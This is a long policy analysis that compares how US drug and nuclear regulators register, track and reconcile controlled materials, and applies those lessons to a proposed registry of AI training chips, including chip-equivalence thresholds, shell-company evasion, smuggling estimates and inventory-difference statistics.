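The DEA's main sanction against a registrant is to revoke the registration. The agency can do so if the registrant lied on the application, has a felony drug conviction, has lost state authority to handle controlled drugs, has been barred from Medicare or has acted against the public interest. Revocation can put a wholesaler or pharmacy out of business, because suppliers can no longer lawfully sell it those drugs.

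The process normally starts with an "order to show cause", which invites the registrant to a hearing at least 30 days later. The DEA can suspend the registration at once and hold the hearing afterwards only if there is an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", a phrase the law did not define until 2016.

In 2016 Congress passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act. The Act defined the "imminent danger" needed to suspend a registration immediately as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse would occur without the suspension. It also let registrants facing an order to show cause offer a plan to correct their faults. Supporters wanted clearer rules for companies and a reliable supply for patients. John Mulrooney, then the DEA's chief administrative law judge, and a colleague argued in a 2017 law review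 article that the definition made it nearly impossible to suspend a manufacturer or distributor. A wholesaler is several steps away from the patient, so it is hard to show that its lapses pose an immediate threat.

The *Washington Post* and *60 Minutes* reported in October 2017 on the drug industry's lobbying for the law. Within days its main House sponsor, Tom Marino, withdrew as the nominee to lead White House drug policy. Members of Congress introduced repeal bills, which did not pass. But the law can't have caused the whole decline in suspensions, because most of it came before the law passed. The *Post* had reported in 2016 that immediate suspensions fell from 65 in fiscal 2011 to nine in fiscal 2014.

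Under the law, the DEA still issued 41 immediate suspensions and 135 orders to show cause in fiscal 2025, which it calls a record for the two combined. That is only about one action for every 12,500 registrants. Many of the cases are small. Ten of the 16 decisions and orders on the DEA's list for October 2026 name individual clinicians. Mulrooney was worried about large companies, and the totals don't show how many of those the DEA has suspended.

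The choice of emergency standard would matter a great deal for a chip registry, because a thousand H100s could pass the draft treaty's limit in about 23 days. A regulator who had to give 30 days' notice might hold the hearing after the run had finished. It would probably also be harder to prove that an unfinished model poses an immediate threat of death than to prove that a drug wholesaler does. A chip law would do better to treat a suspected breach of the training limit as sufficient grounds for suspension.

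Revocation alone would also be weaker for chips than for drugs. A pharmacy that loses its suppliers soon runs out of tablets, but a data center would still have its chips, and the regulator would need power to have them switched off or removed. Revocation also requires a law that makes registration a condition of owning the chips, not just a record of who holds them. NRC licensing does this for uranium, and the license also obliges holders to admit inspectors.

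### Fictitious firms

A register's reliability depends on how well the regulator checks applicants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested these checks several times by setting up companies that did no real business and trying to obtain radioactive materials. Hospitals and industry use materials of this kind, but they could also go into a "dirty bomb", which spreads contamination with ordinary explosives. The NRC grades them from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5, on a scale unrelated to the Roman-numeral categories above. Under agreements with the NRC, many states issue the licenses for these materials.

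GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) found that the controls worked in two of three cases. In the third, a fictitious company got a license and then secured commitments from sellers for several category 3 quantities. Together these made up a category 2 quantity, which would have faced stricter controls as a single order. Each sale looked acceptable by itself, and no central system tracked category 3 purchases.

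The next test went worse for the NRC. In GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used shell companies and fraudulent licenses to buy material from two American vendors. GAO wanted the NRC to immediately require sellers to verify category 3 licenses with the regulator. The NRC replied in a 2023 letter that the Commission had ordered work on a license-verification rule in December 2021, before GAO's report came out.

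By 2024 the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations that GAO had made since 2012, including central tracking of category 3 sources and licenses. GAO then suggested that Congress consider ordering the NRC to do so. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that its existing requirements kept materials in every category safe and secure. The two agencies disagree partly about which harms should set the threshold. The NRC mainly considers prompt deaths and direct radiation injuries, which a small source would rarely cause. GAO also wants it to count the economic and social harm from contaminating a city center, which would justify stricter control of smaller quantities.

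Chip smugglers have used shell companies too. In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged four people with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China. They alleged that the group bought chips through a Florida company with a real-estate name but no real-estate business, and that about 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, reached China. A register could have made this harder if the seller had been required to check the buyer with the regulator, and if someone had asked why a real-estate company needed 400 accelerators. But a shell company could register under its real name and invent a plausible business. GAO's tests suggest that sellers should confirm each registration with the agency that issued it, and that the agency should add up a buyer's purchases across all sellers before the next sale goes through.

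### Measuring chips on one scale

US export rules measure a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations it does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by the bits means that a chip that does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16 has the same TPP in both formats, so a manufacturer can't make it look slower by choosing a different format.

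Under the limits that BIS, the export-control bureau, adopted in October 2023, a data-center chip falls in the most tightly controlled group if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough. BIS added the density test partly to stop buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of smaller chips.

These limits determine which chip models to control, regardless of quantity. A registry for detecting training also needs a limit on the combined capacity of a group of chips. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 16 H100-equivalents, or a combined TPP of 253,184. They add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a training run across small groups of chips. A group of chips that exceeds either limit is a "covered" cluster.

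A mixed holding can be converted much as the NRC converts isotopes. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so it counts as 4,992 ÷ 15,824, or about 0.32 of an H100. Take a company with 10 H100s and 24 A100s of the 40-gigabyte version in one building:

| | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 H100s | 158,240 | 10.0 | 800 GB |
| 24 A100s | 119,808 | 7.6 | 960 GB |
| Together | 278,048 | 17.6 | 1,760 GB |
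| Limit | 253,184 | 16.0 | 1,280 GB |

Each group alone would be under both limits, but together they are over both. If the law counted each model separately, the company could stay unregistered by buying several different models.

The memory limit is the stricter one for several common chips. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them exceed the memory limit with only 10 H100-equivalents of computing power. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s exceed it with about 5. Anyone who remembers the rule as "16 H100-equivalents" will get these cases wrong. A registry should probably publish the maximum number of chips for each model alongside the formula, and revise the limits as better algorithms make the same chips more capable.

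### Whose chips count together

Suppose a company wants about a thousand H100s without registering. It sets up 63 affiliates in 63 buildings and gives each one 16 chips, the most a site can hold without registering, for a total of 1,008. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 per site, all 63 would cost about $31.5 million. If the chips could work together at half their rated speed, they would pass the draft treaty's training limit in about 23 days. Ordinary internet links would slow them down, perhaps by a lot, but the company might be willing to wait a few months.

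Scher and colleagues anticipate some of this. Their definition counts chips in different places as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together" or have fast enough links. The draft also forbids owners to split up an existing cluster to escape the rules, or to rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Under these rules, the 63 sites become a covered cluster when they start training together. But the affiliates never had to register, so an inspector would have no list of sites to visit and might not learn that the sites were connected until the run was over.

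Counting by owner closes most of this gap. The parent company would be 63 times over the limit as soon as it bought the chips, before any training began, and this would be visible in the sales records. A January 2025 export control rule came close to this approach. It would have let exporters send each final recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

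The law would still have to define an owner. In September 2025, BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, then suspended the change for a year that November. A 50% test is clear, but an evader can hold 49% of each affiliate and put a friend in charge. A safer rule would count all the chips that one person or group controls in practice, whatever the shareholdings. It would also count rented chips toward the customer's total, because a developer could own no chips and rent 16 from each of 63 cloud companies.

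However, counting by owner also catches many harmless holders. A university with 40 departments and four H100s in each would have 160, even if the departments had never connected their machines. Requiring it to put all 160 in a guarded facility would be absurd. A registry could avoid this by following the NRC's ladder, using the owner's total to decide who must register and the size and connections of each cluster to decide how closely to inspect it. The university and the parent of the 63 affiliates would each fill in a form once a year, but the parent's form would give inspectors 63 addresses to ask about.

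## Recording every transfer

Nuclear and drug regulators keep their lists current by requiring records of each transfer, usually one from the sender and one from the receiver. If a crate leaves one warehouse and never reaches the next, the sender's record has no matching record from the receiver, and someone can ask where the crate went. The method works like double-entry bookkeeping, and it fails when both parties lie or nobody compares the records.

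### A shipment of uranium

The eCFR's *Nuclear material transaction reports* requires both the sender and the receiver to report any transfer that contains at least one gram of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium. The sender must file by the close of business on the next working day, and the receiver within ten days of the material's arrival. Both reports go to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, the national database.

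People in the industry still call the report Form 741, after the paper form it replaced. As Shoemaker explains in *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports* (2020), license holders also use it to correct their recorded inventory. Without those corrections, the database would gradually diverge from the plant's own books even if every shipment arrived intact.

The two reports on a shipment of powder rarely agree exactly. The Virginia plant might measure 20,000 grams of uranium-235 and the Washington plant 19,960. The missing 40 grams could be an error in either measurement, powder stuck to the container, or theft. Under the rules, the receiving plant has to investigate and resolve a difference that is significant compared with the known uncertainty of the measurements, but can accept a small one. For thorium and unenriched uranium, which have their own reporting rule,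 the eCFR gives license holders 30 days to resolve any discrepancy the NRC finds in their reports.

Foreign senders don't report to the NRC, so the American receiver of an import must fill in both halves of the report and independently test the material's weight and enrichment. A US chip registry would have the same problem with most of its entries, since factories in Asia make most advanced chips. Its rules could likewise require importers to read each chip's identity on arrival instead of copying the supplier's packing list.

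These rules look fairly stable. In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a security overhaul and named four other parts of its regulations as the main ones affected.

The national database is a poor model for chips in that it records quantities rather than individual objects. It can show that a plant received 20 kilograms of uranium-235, but not which cans the material came in. That is reasonable for powder, which the plant will soon mix with other powder. A chip registry that recorded only quantities would let a data center send 1,000 new accelerators to a smuggler, replace them with 1,000 old ones, and still report the right total.

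### Radioactive sources with serial numbers

The NRC runs another database, the National Source Tracking System, that does track individual objects. A sealed source is a capsule of radioactive material that hospitals use to treat cancer and industrial firms use to inspect welds. After Congress ordered a tracking system in 2005, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) issued a rule requiring manufacturers to give each of the more dangerous sources a unique serial number. The system began operating in December 2008.

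The tracking system for sealed radioactive sources is probably the closest existing match to a chip registry. Like AI chips, sealed sources are durable, useful and easy to count, and private firms trade them routinely. The eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* lists five events that a license holder must report. The right-hand column below gives a suggested equivalent for chips.

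| Event | Main details reported to the NRC | Possible chip equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Maker, model, serial number, radioactive material, strength, date | Maker, model, device ID, speed, memory, date |
| Transfer | Recipient's license number and shipping address, shipping date, expected arrival date | Buyer's registration number and delivery address, same dates |
| Receipt | Sender's name, address and license number, date of receipt | Seller's registration number, date, building |
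| Disassembly | Serial number, date | Removal of a chip from its server |
| Disposal | Waste shipment number, container, date, method | Recycler, date, proof of destruction |

The expected arrival date lets the system flag a late shipment without anyone having to report it. Accelerators usually ship inside servers, often eight to a machine, but a technician can take them out and sell them separately. A registry that tracked only servers would lose track of the chips once they were removed.

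License holders must report each event by the close of the next business day, and correct an error within five business days of discovering it. Every January they compare the database with the sources they actually hold, fix any discrepancies, and confirm by the end of the month that the data are correct. So an error that goes unnoticed in March should be fixed by the end of the following January.

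The system is small. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Supporting Statement for NRC Form 748*, about 977 license holders report to it and enter around 36,000 transactions a year online. An online submission takes about five minutes and covers three transactions on average. Running the system costs the NRC about $3.4 million a year. The designers also added 97 optional fields, such as a package number, for the convenience of license holders, but nobody has ever used them.

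A chip registry would have to handle millions of chips, but the amount of work would depend mainly on the number of shipments and mistakes. Chips move in bulk, and the registry could accept one report for many chips, as the NRC does for radioactive sources. A server maker could upload a file of 10,000 device IDs about as easily as a file of ten.

Mistakes were the main problem when the system was new. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010) examined shipments that senders had reported but receivers apparently had not. In December 2009, 106 of 560 transfers (about 19%) had gone at least six months without a recorded receipt. The following April, 242 of 1,276 (also about 19%) had gone at least 30 days without one.

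None of this showed that anyone had lost a source, and NRC staff knew of no losses during the audit. Some of the missing receipts were in a backlog. Other entries described shipments that had never happened, or sources too weak to need tracking. The software also created duplicates when the receiver's report arrived first. The receiver had to create a placeholder for the shipment, and the sender's report then appeared as a second shipment that nobody had received.

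The auditors traced most of these errors to manual data entry. License holders were supposed to report online, but this required a notarized identity declaration, a smart card, a card reader and compatible software. Nearly half of those surveyed said they had waited two to six months for access. By May 2010, only about 41% of license holders had an approved user, and many of the others sent faxes, some blank or illegible. A contractor typed in about 70% of the transactions in December 2009.

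False alarms at this rate would help a smuggler, because one more missing receipt wouldn't stand out among 242. A chip registry could prevent duplicates by having the receiver confirm the sender's entry. But a busy clerk might confirm it without opening the boxes, and the receipt would then be weak evidence that the chips had arrived. A better system would have the receiver scan the chips first and the software compare the lists.

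Only about 1% of reports now arrive by mail or fax, so the NRC has largely removed the worst cause of errors. But it hasn't closed the gap that GAO's fictitious company exploited. In 2025 the NRC still listed the recommendation to add category 3 sources as open.

### A bottle of oxycodone

The DEA's controls start before a drug is made. Each year it sets a production quota for every Schedule I and II drug, the most restricted groups, and divides it among manufacturers. Companies that press the raw ingredient into tablets need a quota to buy it. A quota limits how much anyone can divert and gives the DEA a figure to compare with reported sales. None of the chip registry designs includes an equivalent limit on total production.

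To order oxycodone, a Schedule II drug, a pharmacy must use a DEA order form or an electronic order signed with a digital certificate. The DEA prints the buyer's name, address and registration number on the paper form, and the supplier may ship only to that address. The supplier records what it sent and reports it to the DEA, while the pharmacy records what arrived and keeps its copy of the order. For drugs in Schedules III to V, ordinary invoices are enough.

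Manufacturers and distributors also report their transactions, generally every quarter, to a database called ARCOS (Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System). It covers Schedule I and II drugs, Schedule III narcotics and a few others. A sale from a manufacturer to a wholesaler produces two reports that the DEA can compare. A sale from a wholesaler to a pharmacy produces only one, because pharmacies don't report to ARCOS. The pharmacy keeps its half of the record on its premises until an investigator asks for it.

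Unlike nuclear license holders, drug distributors must run a system to spot suspicious orders and report the ones they find to the DEA. Under the law, an order is suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or departs substantially from the customer's normal pattern. Congress had good reason to give sellers this job, because a wholesaler sees an order before shipping it, while the DEA may not see the sale for months.

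### What the opioid records showed

The public learned what was in ARCOS in July 2019, after the *Washington Post* and the owner of the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* went to court for the data. Companies had distributed about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States from 2006 to 2012. The annual total rose from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion. West Virginia received about 66 pills a year for every resident, the highest rate of any state. The *Gazette-Mail* had reported in 2016 that one pharmacy in Kermit, a West Virginia town of about 400 people, received nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years.

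Comparing the sender's and receiver's records would not have exposed the problem in Kermit. A registered wholesaler sold the pills to a registered pharmacy, and both could have recorded every bottle correctly. The quantity was suspicious, but an analyst could see that only by comparing the sales with the size of the town or with sales to similar pharmacies elsewhere.

The Justice Department's Inspector General concluded in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond to the opioid crisis and had not used its data or its strongest enforcement powers effectively. The DEA also raised the production quota for oxycodone roughly fourfold between 2002 and 2013, while overdose deaths were rising, and did not cut it substantially until 2017.

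The DEA kept worse records of suspicious orders than of sales. It had set up a central database for suspicious-order reports in 2008, but the Inspector General found that the database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The rest generally reported to local field offices, which didn't add the reports to the database. An analyst in Washington who searched the database for a particular pharmacy would therefore have missed most of the reports about it.

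Many warnings never reached the DEA. According to the Justice Department, the wholesaler McKesson filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, all connected to one incident. McKesson had already paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle similar claims, and in 2017 it paid $150 million.

Courts have disagreed more about distributors' duties to the public than about their duties to the DEA. In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the revocation of a wholesaler's registration. It agreed with the DEA that a distributor must report a suspicious order and then either refuse to ship it or investigate until the suspicion is gone. In 2022, a federal judge in West Virginia rejected a claim by the city of Huntington and its county against the three largest distributors. The judge found that they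 had not acted unreasonably and that doctors' prescribing had driven the volume of pills. An appeals court overturned that judgment in October 2025 and sent the case back.

The opioid crisis mostly supports the conclusion that complete records do little if nobody analyzes them, but the DEA did use ARCOS to build some cases against distributors, including in the 2000s. The agency also worked with quarterly data and had itself approved the growing supply. Better analysis in 2008 would have produced more leads, but it's less clear that the agency would have acted on them, given how sharply its immediate suspensions fell a few years later.

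States and cities later used the records in lawsuits, and the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion. Analyzing chip records late would be less useful, because a lawsuit can't undo the release of a dangerous model, though the prospect of a large penalty might deter some companies from training one.

A registry can catch suspicious orders sooner at little expense. Until 2018, a distributor couldn't see whether a pharmacy was also buying from its competitors. The DEA then began telling distributors how many others had recently sold a particular drug to a customer, and Congress soon required it to share more. A chip registry that added up each buyer's purchases could share the totals with sellers from the start and hold unusual orders until someone had reviewed them.

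### A chip from foundry to data center

An advanced accelerator usually changes hands several times before anyone trains a model on it. A foundry such as TSMC etches the processor onto a silicon wafer. A packaging plant, often owned by the same company, joins the processor to its memory. A server maker then installs several finished modules in one machine. The server may go straight to a data center or pass through a distributor and a reseller first. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling.

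| Handover | A paired report would catch | A paired report would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry to packager | Working processors that disappear between plants | Working processors written off as defective |
| Packager to server maker | Modules lost or stolen on the way | Modules that someone later removes from servers |
| Server maker to distributor | Servers that never reach the declared buyer | A buyer that confirms delivery and secretly ships them on |
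| Distributor to reseller | A sale that only one of the firms reports | A false sale that both firms report |
| Reseller to data center | Delivery to somewhere other than the registered site | A data center that confirms servers it never received |

The first handover is the only one that resembles bulk accounting. A standard wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100, and some of them don't work. A dishonest plant could report 20 failures when only ten had occurred and keep ten working processors. The registry would need a test result for each processor and evidence that the plant had destroyed the rejects.

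This end of the chain has few companies to watch. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A foundry or large chip designer also has a lot to lose by falsifying its reports. The small resellers at the other end have less to lose and are harder to monitor.

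This makes the first outgoing reports the most valuable ones in the registry. If Nvidia truthfully reports selling 5,000 accelerators to a server maker, the server maker has to account for 5,000, whatever its own customers claim. A dishonest reseller further down the chain can delay discovery by reporting a fake sale, but it has to name a buyer with a real registration number, and that company will probably object when 5,000 accelerators appear on its account.

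No such chain of reports exists for exported chips. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said BIS had "no reliable way" of knowing where chips went after their first export. Even complete transfer records would miss a customer who rents chips remotely, since nothing is shipped.

### How many chips smugglers have taken

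Smuggling estimates give some idea of how many chips are diverted without such records. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. Tavenner doesn't say who made the estimate, but it is in the same range as the one from the main published model.

That model comes from Epoch AI, a research group. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two figures use different units, and many smuggled chips are faster than an H100. If the average smuggled chip had about one and a half times the computing power of an H100, the figures would match almost exactly. The median estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

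The bottom of the range is based on fairly direct evidence from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rest depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected, which is very hard to estimate. If investigators have found half of the smuggled chips, the total is about 600,000. If they have found a tenth, it is about 3 million, well above Epoch AI's upper limit. Feldgoise uses these two proportions to illustrate how much the total could vary.

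For a 2025 paper published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces. They found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could have been advertising the same chips, or chips they didn't have. Their estimate for all of 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

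Customs statistics are a crude version of a paired report. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it could also have innocent causes. Customs agencies often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are being shipped. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's. With serial numbers, officials could settle the question by tracing each server back to its last reported owner.

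### The Super Micro case

In the largest case so far, the receiver was allegedly part of the scheme. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. One was Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 (Fortune, 2026). NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) names the others as Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

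They allege that the three sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia and arranged for the machines to go on to customers in China. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that the indictment does not name the company. Converge Digest puts the purchases at about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth about $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

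A paired report would probably not have caught this. Super Micro would have reported the sale, the Southeast Asian company would have confirmed delivery, and the two entries would have matched. The onward shipment to China would have had no entry, because neither its sender nor its receiver had any reason to file one.

A visit to the warehouse could have exposed the gap, but prosecutors say the group used thousands of dummy servers to deceive both Super Micro's compliance staff and US officials. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, which they then moved between real and dummy equipment. The method was not new. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee described a 2024 report that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of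 servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection.

A registry should therefore identify chips electronically instead of relying on stickers. Nvidia's chips contain a secret key that is very hard to remove, and an inspector could use it to verify each chip's identity. A dummy server would fail this check immediately because it has no working accelerator. The registry would have to record each chip's electronic identity at the factory, before the chip reached anyone with a reason to change that identity.

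An analyst might also have become suspicious without a site visit, by comparing the company's server purchases with its electricity supply. An eight-chip server of the H100 generation costs roughly $300,000 and draws about 10 kilowatts. $2.5 billion therefore buys about 8,300 servers, which would need about 83 megawatts before cooling, the output of a small power station. A company running that many servers would have an electricity contract for that much power. BIS would have needed foreign help to check this in Southeast Asia, but a domestic regulator with the right legal powers could ask the local utility.

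## Comparing the records with what is on site

Transfer records show what should be on a site, and a physical inventory shows what is there. The NRC and the DEA compare them with the same sum:

inventory difference = opening inventory + receipts − shipments and other removals − closing inventory

The first three figures come from the site's records, and the closing inventory comes from people checking what is on site. A positive result means that something seems to be missing, and a negative one means that the site holds more than its records show. The table shows the calculation for three invented sites.

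| | Uranium plant (kg of uranium-235) | Pharmacy (oxycodone tablets) | Data center (accelerators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 400.0 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Plus receipts | 1,000.0 | 60,000 | 8,000 |
| Minus shipments and other removals | 980.0 | 61,500 | 5,000 |
| Should be present | 420.0 | 2,500 | 103,000 |
| Closing inventory | 418.8 | 1,900 | 102,940 |
| Inventory difference | 1.2 | 600 | 60 |

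The 1.2 kilograms of uranium may not be missing, because every figure in that column has some measurement error. Tablets and chips can be counted, so the other two differences must come from a loss or a mistake that someone could in principle find.

### Measurement error and the NRC's limits

Item accounting works for uranium only while it sits in a container. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an item as a discrete quantity or container that is not undergoing processing and has its own identity and recorded contents. A sealed can of uranium powder is an item. Once a worker pours the powder into a furnace, the plant has to use bulk accounting, which means weighing and sampling the material until it goes into another labeled can.

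The standard error of the inventory difference measures how far the result would typically differ from zero at a plant that had lost nothing. Suppose the four measured figures for the uranium plant have standard errors of 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 kilograms. Independent errors partly cancel, so the accountant adds the squares of the standard errors and takes the square root: √(0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09) ≈ 0.95 kilograms. The apparent loss of 1.2 kilograms is about 1.3 standard errors. If nothing were missing, measurement error would produce an apparent loss at least that large about one time in ten.

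The NRC limits both the difference between the records and what is on site and the standard error of that difference. The table gives the rules for processing plants. The Category I column follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* as it stood on 13 August 2026.

| | Category III | Category II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between inventories | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months, after a trial period of counts every 2 months |
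| Time to work out the result | 60 days | 60 days | 45 days |
| Limit on measurement error | Two standard errors below 9,000 g of uranium-235 or 0.25% of active inventory, whichever is greater | One standard error below 0.125% of active inventory | One standard error below 0.1% of active inventory |
| Difference that requires action | One that fails a statistical test with a 90% chance of detecting a loss of a size the NRC sets for the site | More than three standard errors and more than 200 g of plutonium or uranium-233, 300 g of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 9,000 g in low-enriched uranium | More than three standard errors and more than 200 g of plutonium or uranium-233, or 300 g of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium |

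"Active inventory" is roughly the sum of all four figures in the balance, leaving out any measurement that appears more than once. A sealed can that stays in the vault throughout the period has the same measured content in the opening and closing inventories, so its error cancels. If nothing cancels, the invented uranium plant has an active inventory of about 2,800 kilograms. The Category I rule would then allow a standard error of up to 2.8 kilograms, and the plant's is 0.95. The plant would have to investigate a difference above 2.85 kilograms, three times its standard error, so it can leave its difference of 1.2 kilograms unexplained.

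Enrichment plants, which are hard to shut down, have a separate schedule. They must estimate the uranium inside the running equipment at least every 65 days and count everything else at least every 370 days. Data center owners would want a similar arrangement, since they lose money whenever the chips stop.

A Category II plant that exceeds a limit must investigate and send the NRC a report with the probable reasons and its corrective actions. A Category I plant must also compare its latest inventory difference with its past ones, because a sudden two-kilogram difference is cause for concern at a plant whose differences are usually within half a kilogram. The NRC can order the plant to repeat the whole inventory.

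Either way, the plant then adjusts its books to match what it found. The next period starts from the new figure, so an unexplained loss of a kilogram no longer shows in the running total. An employee could exploit this by taking a little each period, which is one reason the rules for Category I plants also require staff to look for patterns across successive tests of each process.

Those tests are much quicker than the inventory. A Category I plant must have at least a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of five formula kilograms from a single process within three working days for the most sensitive material. If a test suggests a loss larger than that, the plant must generally stop the process concerned and phone the NRC within 24 hours. It may close the matter only by finding a clerical error that clearly caused the result, identifying another specific cause, or showing that it lost nothing.

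### How large a loss can go unnoticed

Inspectors need an alarm threshold high enough that measurement error rarely leads them to accuse an honest plant, but low enough to catch small thefts. A common compromise is to raise the alarm when the difference between the records and the measured stock exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which happens at an honest plant 5% of the time. A real loss of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. A loss has to be twice that size, or 3.29 standard errors, to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

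For the invented uranium plant, 3.29 standard errors is about 3.1 kilograms. The NRC's trigger of three standard errors produces far fewer false alarms, with a false loss flagged in about one in 740 inventories, but it can also miss larger real losses. A loss would have to reach 4.6 standard errors, or 4.4 kilograms, to have a 95% chance of setting off the trigger.

In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT applied the 3.29 rule to the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho, a result Lyman (2005) revisited in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* The plant was to process 800 metric tons of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 7,500 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA expected an uncertainty of about 1% at such plants, or 75 kilograms at Rokkasho. Multiplying by 3.29 gives a smallest detectable loss of about 246 kilograms.

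The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, is 8 kilograms. The annual balance at Rokkasho would therefore have had less than a 95% chance of revealing the loss of 30 bombs' worth. To detect the loss of 8 kilograms reliably, the plant would have to reduce its measurement error from 1% to about 0.03%.

More frequent inventories would also shrink the error. In one week the plant would handle about 144 kilograms of plutonium, and 3.29 times 1% of that is 4.7 kilograms, which is below 8 kilograms. Miller reached a similar conclusion about weekly inventories. But Lyman says that cleaning out, measuring and reconciling a large plant takes about a week, so a plant inventoried every week would never run. Operators can instead estimate the contents of pipes and tanks while the plant is running, though less accurately.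 Weekly checks are also less effective at detecting slow theft, since someone could take 8 kilograms over a year at about 150 grams a week.

The IAEA responded to these limits by adopting a weaker goal based on what the measurements could detect, and later stopped using that goal as well. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the agency's outside advisers had recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% with false alarms below 5%. Inspectors can raise the detection probability by lowering the alarm threshold, but this also causes more false alarms, and operators tired of false alarms have ignored or even switched off detection systems. Lyman argued in 2005 that better detection justified more false alarms after the attacks of September 2001, much as travelers had accepted stricter airport screening.

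Miller's calculation covers only the balance. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, which can show that someone has opened a tank even when the balance cannot show whether any material was removed. Kuperman and colleagues think these are useful but no substitute for better accounting, because much of a reprocessing plant consists of pipes, valves and pumps that cameras cannot usefully monitor.

### Plutonium in the gloveboxes

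Large differences occur, and they can take years to explain. Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai started up in 1988 and soon had trouble with plutonium powder sticking to the inside of its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. By 1994 the difference had grown to about 69 kilograms. The operator's instruments could measure the stuck powder in place, but with an overall uncertainty of about 15%, or some 10 kilograms. Even if all 69 kilograms were in the gloveboxes, those measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

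The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kilograms, which could still have been more than the amount needed for a bomb.

The neighboring reprocessing plant had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan reported that, over a quarter century of operation, the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the estimates for its incoming fuel implied. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the metal tubes that had held the fuel and 29 to radioactive decay, leaving 59 unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, points out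 that each year's difference may be under 8 kilograms while the total over several years is well above it.

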